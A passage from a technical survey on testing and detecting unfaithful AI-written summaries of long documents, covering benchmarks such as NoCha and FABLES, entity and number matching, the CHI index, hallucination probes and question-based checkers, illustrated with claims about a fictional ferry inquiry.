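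The choice of books is another limitation. Most are romances, fantasies or thrillers, and few people read inquiry reports for pleasure. However, the lawyers and officials who worked on an inquiry know its report well and could label a summary in the same way. The books are also no longer new, so current models may have learned about them in training.

### Planting errors

Planting errors in a correct summary takes much less work. In a summary of the ferry report, changing "A manager ordered Osei to sail" to "Engineer Lindqvist ordered Osei to sail" creates a distortion, and adding "Inspector Helen Marsh warned the operator" creates a fabrication. The researcher knows the position and type of each error in advance, so recall is easy to measure separately for people, places and events.

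Planting errors in a summary gives true labels only if the original summary was correct and the change makes it wrong. Neither is certain with a long source. If nearly every machine summary of a book contains errors, as in *FABLES*, many errors will be present before any are planted. The test counts these as faithful, so a detector that catches one is marked as raising a false alarm.

A planted statement can also turn out to be true. A quick search of the source can rule that out for an invented name, but for an invented event, such as a refusal to sail, the researcher has to check the whole source, which planting was supposed to avoid.

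Planted errors may also be easier to catch than natural ones. Natural errors often arise where the source is hard to follow, for example where a character lies or "he" could refer to several people. A planted error, such as a swapped name, may contradict a plain sentence in the source. It may also clash with the rest of the summary, so that a detector can find it without the source. Running the detector without the source tests for this, because better-than-chance results would show that planted errors can be detected from the summary alone.

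Planted errors can also be harder to catch, if someone alters one small detail in an otherwise correct sentence. The mix of easy and hard errors in a test therefore affects how good a detector looks. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) shows how much difficulty can change the results, though for wrong citations rather than summaries. Across fourteen model configurations, recall ranged from 93 to 100 percent on easy cases and from 52 to 83 percent on hard ones. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 97 percent of the easy cases and 54 percent of the hard ones.

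A model may recognise the change from memory if the book is famous. Some test builders replace the main names in the novel itself to prevent this, but it doesn't always work. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo, given excerpts from novels altered in this way, recognised the originals and identified the changed names.

### True and false claims in pairs

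Karpinska and colleagues combined the two approaches by asking people who knew a book to write false claims about it. Their dataset, NoCha, contains 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 books, which average 127,000 tokens. Of these books, 63 are from 2023 or 2024. For each pair, a reader wrote a true claim and then a false one about the same event or character, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, though in about 30 percent of the pairs a model supplied one of the two claims. The dataset cost $3,330.

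In an example on the NoCha website, a character called Nusis tries to work out what type of portal a key opens. She fails in the true claim and succeeds in the false one. The reader explains that the supposed key is the cure for a poisoning. Someone checking the claim has to connect Nusis's failure with what the book reveals about the object.

Readers judged that 12.4 percent of a sample of 121 pairs depend on one or two sentences, 39.7 percent on a longer passage, and 47.9 percent on the whole book.

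In NoCha, second readers checked 152 claims from six books and agreed with 148 of the labels (97.4 percent). Agreement was lower in *FABLES*, probably because its readers had to judge whatever the summariser wrote, while NoCha's readers could choose clear-cut facts. NoCha's labels are therefore cleaner, but people made up its false claims, so they are not errors from a summariser.

A model reads the book with one claim at a time and gets credit only if it labels both the true and the false claim in a pair correctly. This penalises a model that favours one answer, since calling everything true gets half the claims right but no pairs. Random guessing gets 25 percent of pairs. If a model is right on true claims with probability *a* and on false claims with probability *b*, independently, its expected pair accuracy is *a* × *b*. GPT-4o's 55.8 percent, the best result among the models Karpinska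 and colleagues tested, would correspond to about 75 percent on single claims. The human figure of 97.4 percent is for single claims and would correspond to about 95 percent on pairs.

Claude 3 Opus scored 49.4 percent and Gemini 1.5 Pro 48.1 percent, though the models didn't all attempt the same pairs, because some books were too long and Gemini refused others. No open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) beat chance. *CLIPPER* (Pham, Chang and Iyyer, February 2025) gave the leading score as 67.4 percent, for OpenAI's o1-preview. That model is old now, so its score is a poor guide to what current models can do.

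*Mindscape-Aware Retrieval Augmented Generation for Improved Long Context Understanding* (2025) reports up to 56 percent for a specially trained model with 14 billion parameters. This isn't comparable to the earlier results because it covers only the small public part of NoCha, which consists of classic novels that models have probably seen in training. Karpinska and colleagues keep the rest private, partly for copyright reasons and partly so that developers can't train on it.

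Paired tests also create a shortcut if a system knows which claims belong together. *SciTrue* (2026) describes an entry in a contest on checking scientific claims. Combining several models gave a pair accuracy of 72 or 73 percent, and using the pairing raised it to 93.5 percent. In another run, Claude Fable 5 appeared to reach 99.4 percent, but the figure fell to 74.4 percent after correcting for a hidden field linking the claims, which the team's software had used. Claims in a real summary don't come with a matching opposite, so a system couldn't use this shortcut there.

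### Pairs written by a model

Pham and colleagues had models write the pairs. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked from an entire book, only 26.9 percent of the 52 claims checked by hand were free of errors. They then had Claude outline each chapter and write claims from the outlines, which totaled about 8,700 tokens for a book of about 90,000. GPT-4o checked the claims against the outlines. This produced 19,000 claims about 479 public-domain books at 5 cents per claim, compared with about $1.70 for a claim written by a person.

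With this method, 83.3 percent of 66 claims had no errors and 9.1 percent were invalid, meaning that the claim misdescribed the book or the pair didn't work. Many of the invalid claims from the first method were meant to be false but were true. In one, Anne, the heroine of a novel, rejects three proposals because she doesn't love the men. The reviewers noted that this was "not entirely false", since she didn't love them, or didn't yet know that she did.

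Claims based on outlines also make the test easier. Training on these claims raised the pair accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 27.9 to 76.0 percent on similar claims, but only from 16.5 to 32.2 percent on NoCha, where people wrote the claims. Pham and colleagues suggest that human-written claims may depend on small details that outlines leave out. Book summaries contain both kinds of claim, so a detector's performance on them could fall anywhere between its results on the two kinds.

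In a test on claims that span several chapters, one trained model accepted 97 false claims and rejected 37 true ones. Of the false claims it accepted, 43.2 percent had a changed event, 31.6 percent a changed person and 13.7 percent a changed location. One of them placed a stolen herd of cattle with Harrison instead of General Pasquale. These shares depend partly on how often the claim writer changed each type of detail, so they don't show that events are the hardest to check.

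### Labels from other models

In *CLIPPER*, Claude wrote both the outlines and the claims, and GPT-4o filtered the claims by comparing them with the outlines. If an outline is wrong about the book, a claim based on it and the claim's label can both be wrong and still pass the filter.

The risk is greatest when the labelling model resembles the detector. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are unfaithful, and the labelling model finds 70 of them with no false alarms. A detector built on the same model finds the same 70, so its measured precision and recall are perfect even though it misses 30 percent of the errors. A better detector finds 95 of the errors, including those 70. The other 25 count as false alarms because they are labelled faithful, so its measured precision is only 0.74 and it ranks below the weaker detector.

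Using a different model to check the labels helps if the two models make different mistakes. Pham and colleagues chose GPT-4o to filter Claude's claims for this reason. *Narrative World Model* (2026), which describes a memory system for writers of long fiction, partly tests how much this matters. Claude Opus 4.8 had decided the benchmark's correct answers and also answered its questions when each system was scored. The developers then rescored the systems with Gemini 3.1 Pro answering the questions. Their own system's accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.84 and its nearest rival's from 0.57 to 0.43, but the ranking of the leading systems stayed the same.

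This suggests the shared model raised the scores but didn't decide the winner, although Gemini may just be worse at the task. Given the right chapter, Gemini matched the benchmark's answer on 175 of 176 questions, so the answers are unlikely to be quirks of Opus. But two models can make the same mistake, and only a person who knows the book would catch it.

The usual safeguard is to check a sample by hand. *SagaScale* (2026), a set of 1,124 questions about novels, uses GPT-4o to grade answers, and people graded 100 of them for comparison. Pham and colleagues reviewed 72 pairs and disagreed with GPT-4o on one. These samples are too small to measure how well a labelling model detects rare errors. If 10 percent of claims are unfaithful, a sample of 100 contains about 10 of them. A model that misses a fifth of unfaithful claims would still catch all 10 about one time in ten.

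### Whether people notice one bad sentence

Human labels can be unreliable when there is only one per summary. A summary is usually defined as unfaithful if even one of its sentences is, but Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that annotators accept a summary when most of its sentences are faithful.

They took four test sets with one label per summary and had five open-weight models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, judge every sentence separately. They then combined the verdicts for each summary in two ways, by taking the minimum and by taking the mean. If one sentence in a three-sentence summary is unfaithful, the minimum is 0, which matches the strict rule, and the mean is 0.67. If annotators follow the strict rule, their labels should correlate better with the minimum.

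To see by how much, suppose each of *M* sentences is faithful with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the judge makes no mistakes. The minimum then matches strict labels exactly, with a correlation of 1. The squared correlation for the mean is

ρ² = *M* *p*^(*M*−1) / (1 + *p* + *p*² + … + *p*^(*M*−1)).

With three sentences and *p* = 0.9, ρ is 0.95, so the expected gap is small. The judge's mistakes can reverse the gap, because one false alarm reduces the minimum to 0 but barely changes the mean.

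Zhang and colleagues calculated how often a judge could be wrong about a sentence before their test became unreliable. The limit was 17.5 percent for AggreFact-CNN and 32.2 percent for AggreFact-Other, and there was no limit for DiverSumm or HaluEval. They labelled the sentences of 25 summaries from each set themselves and found that every judge's error rate was below the limits. The calculation assumes that a judge errs equally often on faithful and unfaithful sentences, which may not be true.

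The check is weakest for AggreFact-Other. More than half of the sampled items were fragments, which left 28 usable sentences. Llama 3.1 8B was wrong about 8 of them, or 28.6 percent. An ordinary 95 percent confidence interval for that error rate runs from about 15 to 47 percent, well past the limit, although Zhang and colleagues report a bootstrap interval that stays below it.

The table gives the correlations for the largest judge, Qwen3-32B. The last two columns cover summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five judges flagged at least one sentence. The researchers reviewed up to 25 of these summaries per set, checking the sentences that all five judges had flagged.

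| Test set | Sentences per summary | Correlation with minimum | Correlation with mean | "Faithful" summaries flagged by all judges | Flagged sentences confirmed unfaithful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AggreFact-CNN | 3.3 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 2.1 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 8.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 3.6 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

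The mean correlated better for all five judges on AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, by up to 0.12. On the other two sets, it correlated better for three of the five. But a small gap doesn't rule out lenient labels. In a simulation based on AggreFact-CNN, the gap was only 0.03 when 60 percent of the labels followed a majority rule.

The manual review is more convincing than the correlations, because it found real errors in summaries that people had approved. It can't show how many such errors exist, since it covered only sentences that all five judges had flagged. Annotators' leniency may not explain all of these errors, because HaluEval includes reference summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail with leftover website text, which the review often counted as unfaithful.

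Lenient labels can pass a good summary despite one fabricated sentence, so a detector that catches the sentence is marked as raising a false alarm, while one that scores the overall impression gets credit. This problem could well be worse for books, which Zhang and colleagues didn't test. If one of a summary's 20 claims is about an invented inspector, the summary is still 95 percent faithful, and the annotator can't quickly reread the book to find the false claim.

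Labelling each claim separately, as the readers did for *FABLES*, makes the inspector harder to overlook, but it doesn't fully solve the problem, because a claim can be partly right. Zhang and colleagues found the same leniency within single sentences in a further test on two other datasets. Kim and colleagues gave their readers a "partial support" label for partly right claims, and the readers used it more often than "unfaithful" for all five summarisers. Kim and colleagues left these claims out when they tested automatic raters, so the results don't show how well the raters handle them.

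## Matching names, numbers and relations against the source

The cheapest way to catch an invented person is to search the source for the name. Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, turned this search into a score called precision-source:

precision-source = entities in the summary with a match in the source / all entities in the summary.

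In one of their examples, a machine summary of a BBC article compares coffee drinkers in Italy and the Netherlands with those in the UK. The article never mentions the UK, so only two of the summary's three country names match and the score is 0.67.

To compute the score, a program that marks names in text, called a named-entity recogniser, lists the people, places, buildings, organisations, nationalities and named events in the summary. Nan and colleagues leave out dates, times and numbers because their form varies too much. The program then looks up each name in the source, ignoring capitalisation. A name of several words counts as found if any part of it appears, so "Obama" in the source is enough for "Barack Obama", but a match on a word like "the" doesn't count. Names without a match may be fabricated, and a list of them is more useful to a reviewer than the score.

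The table shows what happens to the five claims about the ferry.

| Claim | Names to look up | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A (fabricated person) | Helen Marsh | Flagged |
| B (fabricated event) | Osei | Passed |
| C (distortion) | Lindqvist, Osei | Passed |
| D (true but unsupported) | Bergen, Norway | Flagged only if "Norway" is missing |
| E (faithful) | None | Passed |

The search catches A but misses B and C, whose names are all real. The result for D depends on the inquiry report's wording. If the report only uses "Norwegian", the search flags "Norway", although any reader could infer the country, and it misses the unsupported part about the second-largest city. E passes because it contains nothing to look up. A program that also listed job titles would search for "chief engineer" and wrongly flag E if the inquiry report called Lindqvist the "head of engineering".

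If "Norway" does appear, five of the six names match and the summary scores 0.83, even though four of its five claims are unfaithful.

### What a missing name is worth

Akani, Favre and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing named entity hallucination risk to ensure faithful summary generation*, checked by hand what a failed match usually means. From 50 machine summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, they took 145 names and quantities with an exact match in the article and 145 without one. Their percentages imply this breakdown for the 145 without a match:

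| What the annotators found | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A different form of something in the article | 86 | 59% |
| Absent, but a reader could infer it | 17 | 12% |
| Absent, and a reader could not infer it | 42 | 29% |

If a detector flagged everything without an exact match, less than a third of its flags would be correct. If it recognised every variant form, such as a date in another format, 42 of its 59 flags (71 percent) would be correct. Most of the work of building a name matcher is therefore in handling variants.

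Names that exactly match the source can also be wrong. The annotators judged that about 10 percent of them appeared in the wrong context, as Lindqvist does in C. In the larger set of summaries from which the sample was drawn, 4.6 percent of the entities had no match. If the annotators' percentages also hold for that set, 1,000 entities would include about 13 invented names and 95 real names in the wrong context, so a search would miss about seven errors for each one it caught. This estimate is rough because the sample contained only summaries with at least one failed match.

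Akani and colleagues generated many summaries of each BBC article and kept those with the fewest unmatched names. This cut the share of unmatched names from about 28 percent to 7 percent. But when annotators checked ten of the chosen summaries, they judged only 62 percent of the names to be in the right context, compared with 49 percent for the ordinary summaries.

By contrast, Cao and colleagues found that about 30 percent of the 2,838 entities they labelled were absent from the article (half of these were true), and only 1.9 percent were names or numbers from the article in the wrong place. This is probably largely because the summariser was trained on BBC articles, with the first sentence as the summary and the rest as the source. Nan and colleagues found that 21 percent of the names in those human-written summaries had no match in the rest of the article, so a model trained on them learns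 to add names. When they removed such examples from the training data, precision-source rose from 93.6 to 98.2 percent.

Both studies used BART, an older, specialised summariser. Current models don't depend on that one dataset, so the pattern in Akani and colleagues' sample seems the better guide. That pattern also fits the finding from *FABLES* that most errors in book summaries concern events or the states of characters and relationships.

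In Cao and colleagues' data, searching the article for a name correctly showed whether the article supported it for 92.9 percent of the entities. The test left out misplaced names, which a search cannot catch. Accuracy fell to 81.3 percent when the question was whether the name was factually correct, because a search flags a correct addition, such as "Jean-Claude" before Juncker, as well as an invented café name.

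*Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (Lee, Ping and colleagues, 2022) instead measures the share of names without a match, and compares generated text with Wikipedia articles rather than a summarised source. Across 200 texts, this share had a correlation of −0.77 with one researcher's factuality labels, but only −0.46 with a majority vote that included two crowd workers. How well even a simple name search appears to perform can therefore depend on who labels the texts.

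More recently, *Advantages of Domain Knowledge Injection for Legal Document Summarization* (Datta, Goswami and colleagues, 2026) applied the measure to summaries of Indian court judgments averaging about 4,500 words. GPT-4 scored 76.4 percent on 50 judgments, and smaller models that the researchers trained scored from 47 to 84 percent. Summaries made only of copied sentences necessarily scored 100 percent. Many of GPT-4's unmatched names may be variants of names in the source, so its score doesn't mean that it invented a quarter of them. Datta and colleagues point out that the result depends on the recogniser, which may make mistakes on legal text.

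### What length does to a name search

A string search covers 120,000 tokens as thoroughly as 1,000, with little extra computation. If it finds no match for "Marsh", that string does not appear in the source, whereas any method that uses a model to read the source could have skipped a chunk or failed to retrieve the relevant passage.

A long source contains more names, so an invented name is more likely to match one of them by chance. If a share *q* of people would produce a match, the chance of at least one match among *k* unrelated people is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ. For example, if one person in 100 has the first name Helen and one in 1,000 has the surname Marsh, *q* is 0.01 for a match on the first name alone and 0.001 for a match on the surname alone.

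| What counts as a match | News article with 5 people | Inquiry report with 150 people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First name or surname | 5.4% | 81% |
| Surname | 0.5% | 14% |
| Full name | 0.005% | 0.15% |

Accepting a match on any part of a name works well for news. In a source with 150 people, it would miss most invented people whose first names are this common. Ignoring capitals adds more false matches, since a mention of a salt marsh near the harbour would also count as a match for the inspector's name. Removing the acknowledgements and author biography before searching avoids some of these chance matches.

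Requiring a full-name match solves this problem but brings back the false alarms about name variants. If a woman appears in the source only as "Inspector Marsh" and the summary adds her first name, a search for the full name fails. A better design reports full, partial and failed matches separately and shows the reviewer the source line for each partial match. The reviewer can then see in a few seconds, for example, that the only Helen in the inquiry report is a ticket clerk.

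### Aliases across hundreds of pages

Sometimes a summary and its source use different words for the same thing, and in medicine a dictionary can help match them. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, describe a faithful summary that uses "heart attack" where the source uses "myocardial infarction". Their entity score initially gave it 0.272, lower than the 0.298 for a summary with invented conditions. After they mapped synonyms to shared medical concepts, the faithful summary scored 0.470 and the other 0.345. Across 50 medical articles, though, the average gain was only 0.007.

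No dictionary lists the ways a novel refers to its characters, so finding them requires coreference resolution, which means grouping all the names, pronouns and descriptions that refer to the same person. *BookCoref* (Martinelli, Bonomo and colleagues, 2025) tested a plain search for characters' names on *Animal Farm*, *Siddhartha* and *Pride and Prejudice*, with every mention of the characters marked by hand. The search was 95.6 percent precise but found only 18.9 percent of the mentions. Most of the others are pronouns, short forms or descriptions such as "his sister".

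The missing mentions matter little for A, because one match is enough to show that a name is in the source. They matter more for B, where the checker needs every passage about Osei, including those that call him "the captain" or "he". The share of passages missed is smaller than the share of mentions missed, since a page that repeatedly calls him "he" often contains his name as well. For E, the checker has to link Lindqvist to her job, although the source mentions them 200 pages apart.

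Coreference systems have trouble linking mentions that are far apart. In the three books, two mentions of the same character are on average about 35,000 tokens apart, compared with 480 in LitBank, a standard test set made of extracts. Martinelli and colleagues scored several systems from 0 to 100 on how well their groups of mentions matched those made by hand.

| | Whole books | Separate windows of 1,500 tokens |
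| --- | --- | --- |
| Best system as released | 46.6 | 66.5 |
| Best system after training on books | 67.0 | 82.2 |

The score averages three measures, which differ sharply on whole books. The best trained system scored 93.5 on the measure based on links between mentions, but 45.3 on the one that compares whole groups. The system apparently gets most links right but still splits one character into several or merges two into one. Merging is dangerous in a fabrication detector, which would then mistake another captain's refusal to sail for support for the claim about Osei.

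*NovelCR* (Tong and Wang, 2025) also reports a large gap between the best systems and people on English and Chinese novels. *Fast and Accurate Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts* (2026) reports that systems are more likely to resolve pronouns wrongly than names or any other kind of mention. It therefore seems safer to use pronoun links to find passages worth reading than to decide whether to accept or reject a claim.

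Starting from a list of characters makes the task easier. Martinelli and colleagues' own procedure links explicit names and descriptions to the list and has a small language model check each link. It then adds pronouns and other mentions within windows of 1,500 words, and again within groups of ten windows. The procedure scored 80.5 on the three books. They say it works for any long document that comes with a list of names. Inquiry reports often include a list of witnesses, which someone could use to build a directory of people and their aliases once and then check any number of summaries against it.

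### Events as triples

Even a perfect directory can't catch the error in C, where every name is right but the relation is wrong. Nan and colleagues left relations to later work because they are much harder to check. To check them, Katwe and colleagues reduce each clause to a subject, a verb and an object. A parser turns C into (Lindqvist, ordered, Osei), while the inquiry report gives (manager, ordered, Osei). Two triples match if their embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.85, so paraphrases can still match.

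In principle, this catches both B and C. In practice, the threshold has to separate cases that look much alike. The two triples for C share the verb and the object, so their embeddings might be similar enough for C to pass. B has the same problem as in embedding retrieval, since agreeing to sail can look almost as similar as refusing. E compares (chief engineer, reported, leak) with (Lindqvist, reported, leak) and again depends on coreference. (Entailment models can also score triples, and they test for support instead of similarity.)

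Triples also leave out when and where something happened, so a refusal on another occasion would support B. Katwe and colleagues acknowledge that triples can also lose chains of cause and effect. A long source makes these problems worse, because each of its thousands of triples is another chance for a false match.

### Numbers and tolerance

Numbers need looser rules than names, since a good summary may round them or add them up. Katwe and colleagues accept a number if it passes any of four tests.

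| Test | Example of a match |
| --- | --- |
| Same value | "2,500" and "2.5K" |
| Within 5 percent | "approximately 2.5 million" and 2,487,000 |
| Result of arithmetic on numbers in the source | $2.5 billion for a half-year, from quarters of $1.2 and $1.3 billion |
| Same date | "last Tuesday" and the calendar date |

These rules are reasonable for a short article. Their financial articles contain about 11 quantities each, which can form 55 different sums of two numbers. An inquiry report with 500 numbers can form 124,750 sums and as many differences, so a program that tried every pair could find a match for almost any figure. The 5 percent rule could also accept invented numbers. An invented count of 214 passengers would match any number from about 204 to 225, whether that number referred to passengers, metres or pages. If the program applied the rule to years, 1912 would match 2001.

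Katwe and colleagues also record what each number refers to, but they use this only to choose between several possible matches. For a long source, it would be safer to require that both numbers refer to the same thing, so that a number of passengers can match only another number of passengers. Dates, times and casualty figures should probably have to match exactly. Some quantities can't be checked either way. For example, if the source says only that repair costs "doubled", the program has no figure to compare with the one in the summary.

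### CHI without a reference summary

Katwe and colleagues combine the three kinds of matching in the Composite Hallucination Index (CHI), which compares the source and the machine summary with a reference summary written by a person. In the formulas for entities below, *I*, *R* and *G* are the numbers of names in the source, the reference and the machine summary. *IG* is the number of names that the source and the machine summary share, and the other combinations work the same way.

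| Factor | Formula | Without a reference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EF, names in all three texts | 3*IRG* / (*I* + *R* + *G*) | 0 |
| PH, names shared with the reference | 2*RG* / (*R* + *G*) | 0 |
| OF, names shared with the source | 2*IG* / (*I* + *G*) | Near 0 if the source is long |
| NH, names in neither | (*G* − *RG* − *IG* + *IRG*) / *G* | 1 − precision-source |
| LF, content missing from the summary | (*R* − *IR* + *IRG*) / (*R* + *G*) | 0 |

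EF and PH count as good and the other three as bad, so the entity index is

EHI = (e^EF + e^PH) / (e^EF + e^PH + e^OF + e^NH + e^LF).

The quantity index, QHI, uses the same formulas. The relation index, RHI, uses similar formulas, with a sixth factor for triples that appear only in the reference. CHI is the harmonic mean of the three, 3 / (1/EHI + 1/RHI + 1/QHI), so one poor score pulls CHI down.

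A newly published novel or inquiry report usually has no reference summary. Setting *R* and its overlaps to zero leaves

EHI = 2 / (3 + e^(1 − *p*) + e^OF),

where *p* is precision-source. The only part that still responds to fabrication is therefore Nan and colleagues' measure from 2021. With a very long source, OF is close to zero and the index runs from 2/5 = 0.40, when every name has a match, to 2 / (4 + e) = 0.30, when none does. The full CHI runs only from about 0.38 to 0.28.

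Suppose the inquiry report contains 200 names and the summary 10. The index is 0.392 if all ten are real and 0.385 if one is invented, a difference too small to reveal an invented name like Inspector Marsh. The index can also mislead when the source is short, because a name shared with the source counts as "over-focus" when there is no reference to justify it. A summary that repeats every name in a short article and invents none scores 0.298, the same as one in which every name is invented.

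Even when a reference exists, the entity and quantity indexes can never exceed 2e / (2e + 3), or about 0.64, because none of the factors can be negative and EF and PH cannot exceed 1. But Katwe and colleagues' worked examples include an entity score of 0.92 and a quantity score of 0.95, which the published formulas cannot produce.

Their main result, a correlation of 0.66 with human scores, measures how well CHI ranks summarising systems by overall quality, not how well it detects fabrications. They averaged CHI over 100 news articles for each of 16 systems and compared the resulting ranking with an average of human ratings for fluency, coherence, relevance and consistency with the source. Against the consistency rating alone, the correlation was 0.25, which could easily be chance with only 16 systems. The relation index by itself reached 0.51, so combining it with the other two indices made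 the ranking by consistency worse.

For single summaries, CHI's correlation with the consistency rating was 0.084, compared with 0.380 for the fact-checking model MiniCheck. More than 80 percent of the summaries had the top rating, which lowers the correlation for every method, but CHI still did far worse than MiniCheck. Katwe and colleagues recommend MiniCheck for flagging unfaithful summaries and CHI for ranking systems. In their separate test across four subject areas, the average article length in each area ranged from 410 to 1,796 words, so even the longest articles were, on average, about a fiftieth of the length of the inquiry report.

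A reviewer checking one long summary will find the lists behind these indexes more useful than the indexes themselves, because they can immediately check an entry such as "Helen Marsh: no match", while a CHI of 0.37 doesn't show where to look.

### Signals from inside a model

Another way to find doubtful names is to compare the probabilities a language model assigns them with and without the source. Cao and colleagues hide a name *e* in the summary and use a model to estimate its probability, first from the surrounding words *c* alone and then from *c* and the source *S*. If P(*e* | *c*, *S*) is hardly higher than P(*e* | *c*), the source adds little support for the name, which suggests an error. A simple classifier combines the two probabilities with the result of a string search.

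The classifier raised accuracy on whether a name was true from 81.3 percent with string search to 91.0 percent. Accuracy on whether the article supported the name rose only from 92.9 to 93.1 percent, so string search was nearly as accurate for checking faithfulness. In a three-way test, the classifier missed 44 percent of the names absent from the article that were false or impossible to confirm. The model could read only 1,024 tokens at a time, less than 1 percent of the inquiry report, though a newer model could read far more.

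Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, read the signal directly from the model that is writing the text. For each token, the model computes a long list of numbers, *h*, on the way to choosing the next one. Their probe, a small classifier, turns these numbers into a probability that the token belongs to an invented entity:

*p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*),

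where σ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1, and training sets *w* and *b*. A name gets the highest score of any of its tokens. Since the model computes *h* anyway, the check costs almost nothing and can run while the text is being written.

On long answers to factual questions by Llama 3.3 70B, the simple probe had an AUROC of 0.87 and a version that also adjusts the model had 0.90, compared with 0.71 for the best of the usual uncertainty measures. With a threshold that wrongly flags 10 percent of real entities, the better probe caught 72 percent of the invented ones. If one name in 20 is invented, only about a quarter of the probe's flags would be right. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for practical use. Probes also work on text from other models, with AUROC typically 0.02 to 0.04 lower, so checking a text doesn't require access to the model that wrote it.

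The bigger obstacle for summaries is that the probes' training labels depend on web evidence rather than the source document. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each entity, and Obeso and colleagues counted the entity as hallucinated if it found too little evidence. By that standard, a minor character in a new novel would be a hallucination even in an accurate summary, because no web page mentions her. Claim D would pass, because Bergen is Norway's second-largest city.

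A probe might still help with summaries, because the model's internal activations may differ between a name it copied from the source and one it made up. Obeso and colleagues didn't test this, and they say they don't target text that contradicts a supplied document. They also note that many errors are relational, with no single invented name to find, as in C.

They contrast their work with earlier probes by CH-Wang and colleagues (2024), whose training did include summarisation and which aimed to detect content inconsistent with the source. Such a probe is closer to what a reviewer needs, but it still depends on how the writing model processed the source. If the model confused the manager with Lindqvist while reading, its internal state when it writes C may look the same as when it writes something correct. A probe also doesn't show the reviewer which page to check, whereas a name search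 shows the matching lines or confirms that there are none.

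## Asking questions of the summary and the source

A name search misses the error in claim C, "Engineer Lindqvist ordered Osei to sail". The question "Who ordered Osei to sail?" exposes it, because the answer is Lindqvist in the summary but a manager in the inquiry report. Question-based detectors automate this comparison.

The program starts by listing phrases in the summary that could serve as answers, usually names and noun phrases such as "Engineer Lindqvist". A model writes a question for each phrase, and another model answers it from the summary. If that answer isn't the original phrase, the question is probably badly worded and the program discards it. The answering model then takes the remaining questions to the source, and the program compares the two answers to each one. Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022), in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error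 Localization*, give the usual score for a summary with *N* questions as the average similarity of the answers:

score = (1/*N*) × Σ sim(answer from source, answer from summary).

The table shows one possible question for each of the five claims about the ferry.

| Claim | Question | Summary's answer | Inquiry report's answer | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (fabricated person) | Who warned the operator? | Inspector Helen Marsh | Someone else, or none | Flagged |
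| B (fabricated event) | Who refused to sail? | Captain Osei | None | Flagged |
| C (distortion) | Who ordered Osei to sail? | Engineer Lindqvist | A manager | Flagged |
| D (true but unsupported) | Which city did the ferry leave? | Bergen | Bergen | Passed |
| E (faithful) | Who reported a leak? | The chief engineer | Lindqvist | Wrongly flagged |

D would fail on a different question, "What is Norway's second-largest city?", because the inquiry report doesn't contain the answer. E passes only if the program identifies Lindqvist and the chief engineer as the same person.

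### Questions about events that never happened

The question for A assumes only that somebody warned the operator. If a harbour pilot did, the answering model finds the pilot in the inquiry report, and the mismatch with Marsh in the summary reveals the error. B is a harder test because its question, "Why did Osei refuse to sail?", assumes a refusal that never happened, so the inquiry report can't contain a reason for it.

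Suppose the summary invents a refusal by Osei to sail and gives the leak as his reason. Asked why he refused, a model that must always answer may well pick "the leak" from the source, because it is the most likely reason on any page about Osei. The answers then match, and the check misses the invented refusal. "Who refused to sail?" has the same weakness, since Osei is the obvious guess. The answering model must therefore be able to return "unanswerable", and the program has to count that as a mismatch.

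Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020) introduced QAGS, the earliest of these systems, in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*. QAGS asks 20 questions per summary. They trained its answering model on SQuAD 2.0, which includes unanswerable questions, partly because a question built on an invented fact should have no answer in the source. On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, QAGS had a correlation of 0.55 with human judgements, compared with 0.30 for the best word-overlap measure. On one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, its correlation was only 0.17.

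Wang and colleagues also checked 400 of the questions about the BBC summaries by hand. About 8 percent were well formed but had no answer in the article, usually because the summary had invented something. The answering model was a much bigger source of error, giving wrong answers to 1.75 percent of the questions when it read the summary and to 32.5 percent when it read the article.

FEQA, which Durmus, He and Diab (2020), in *FEQA*, developed at about the same time, compares answers by their shared words:

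F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in one answer + words in the other).

An answer of "unanswerable" scores zero, but a correct answer also loses points if it is worded differently. "Donald Trump" (two words) and "the President of the United States Donald Trump" (eight words) have two words in common, so their F1 is 0.40. The answering model behaved correctly on 78 of 100 questions checked. In most of its errors, it failed to recognise an unanswerable question or missed an answer that was there, and it made more mistakes on long articles.

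In *QuestEval*, Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021) generated questions from the source as well as from the summary. Testing whether the summary can answer the questions from the source shows what it leaves out. They also paired questions with unrelated paragraphs during training to teach the answering model to recognise unanswerable questions. Questions from the source don't help to catch fabrications, because a question written from the inquiry report will never mention Marsh. On one set of news summaries, the correlation with human ratings of consistency was 0.47 for questions from the summary alone and 0.42 for both kinds together.

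*QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) then tested each component separately. The table gives average balanced accuracy on whole news summaries from the validation sets of six datasets.

| Version of QAFactEval | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Full system | 0.775 |
| Badly worded questions kept | 0.738 |
| Checks only whether the source has an answer | 0.733 |
| Best guess used even if "unanswerable" | 0.721 |
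| Questions about names only | 0.664 |

Ignoring "unanswerable" verdicts lowers performance by more than five points. Fabbri and colleagues explain that the summary's answer often appears in the source in another context, so the model's best guess can match it by accident, as with Osei. Checking only whether the source has an answer, without comparing the answers, achieves most of the full system's advantage over chance.

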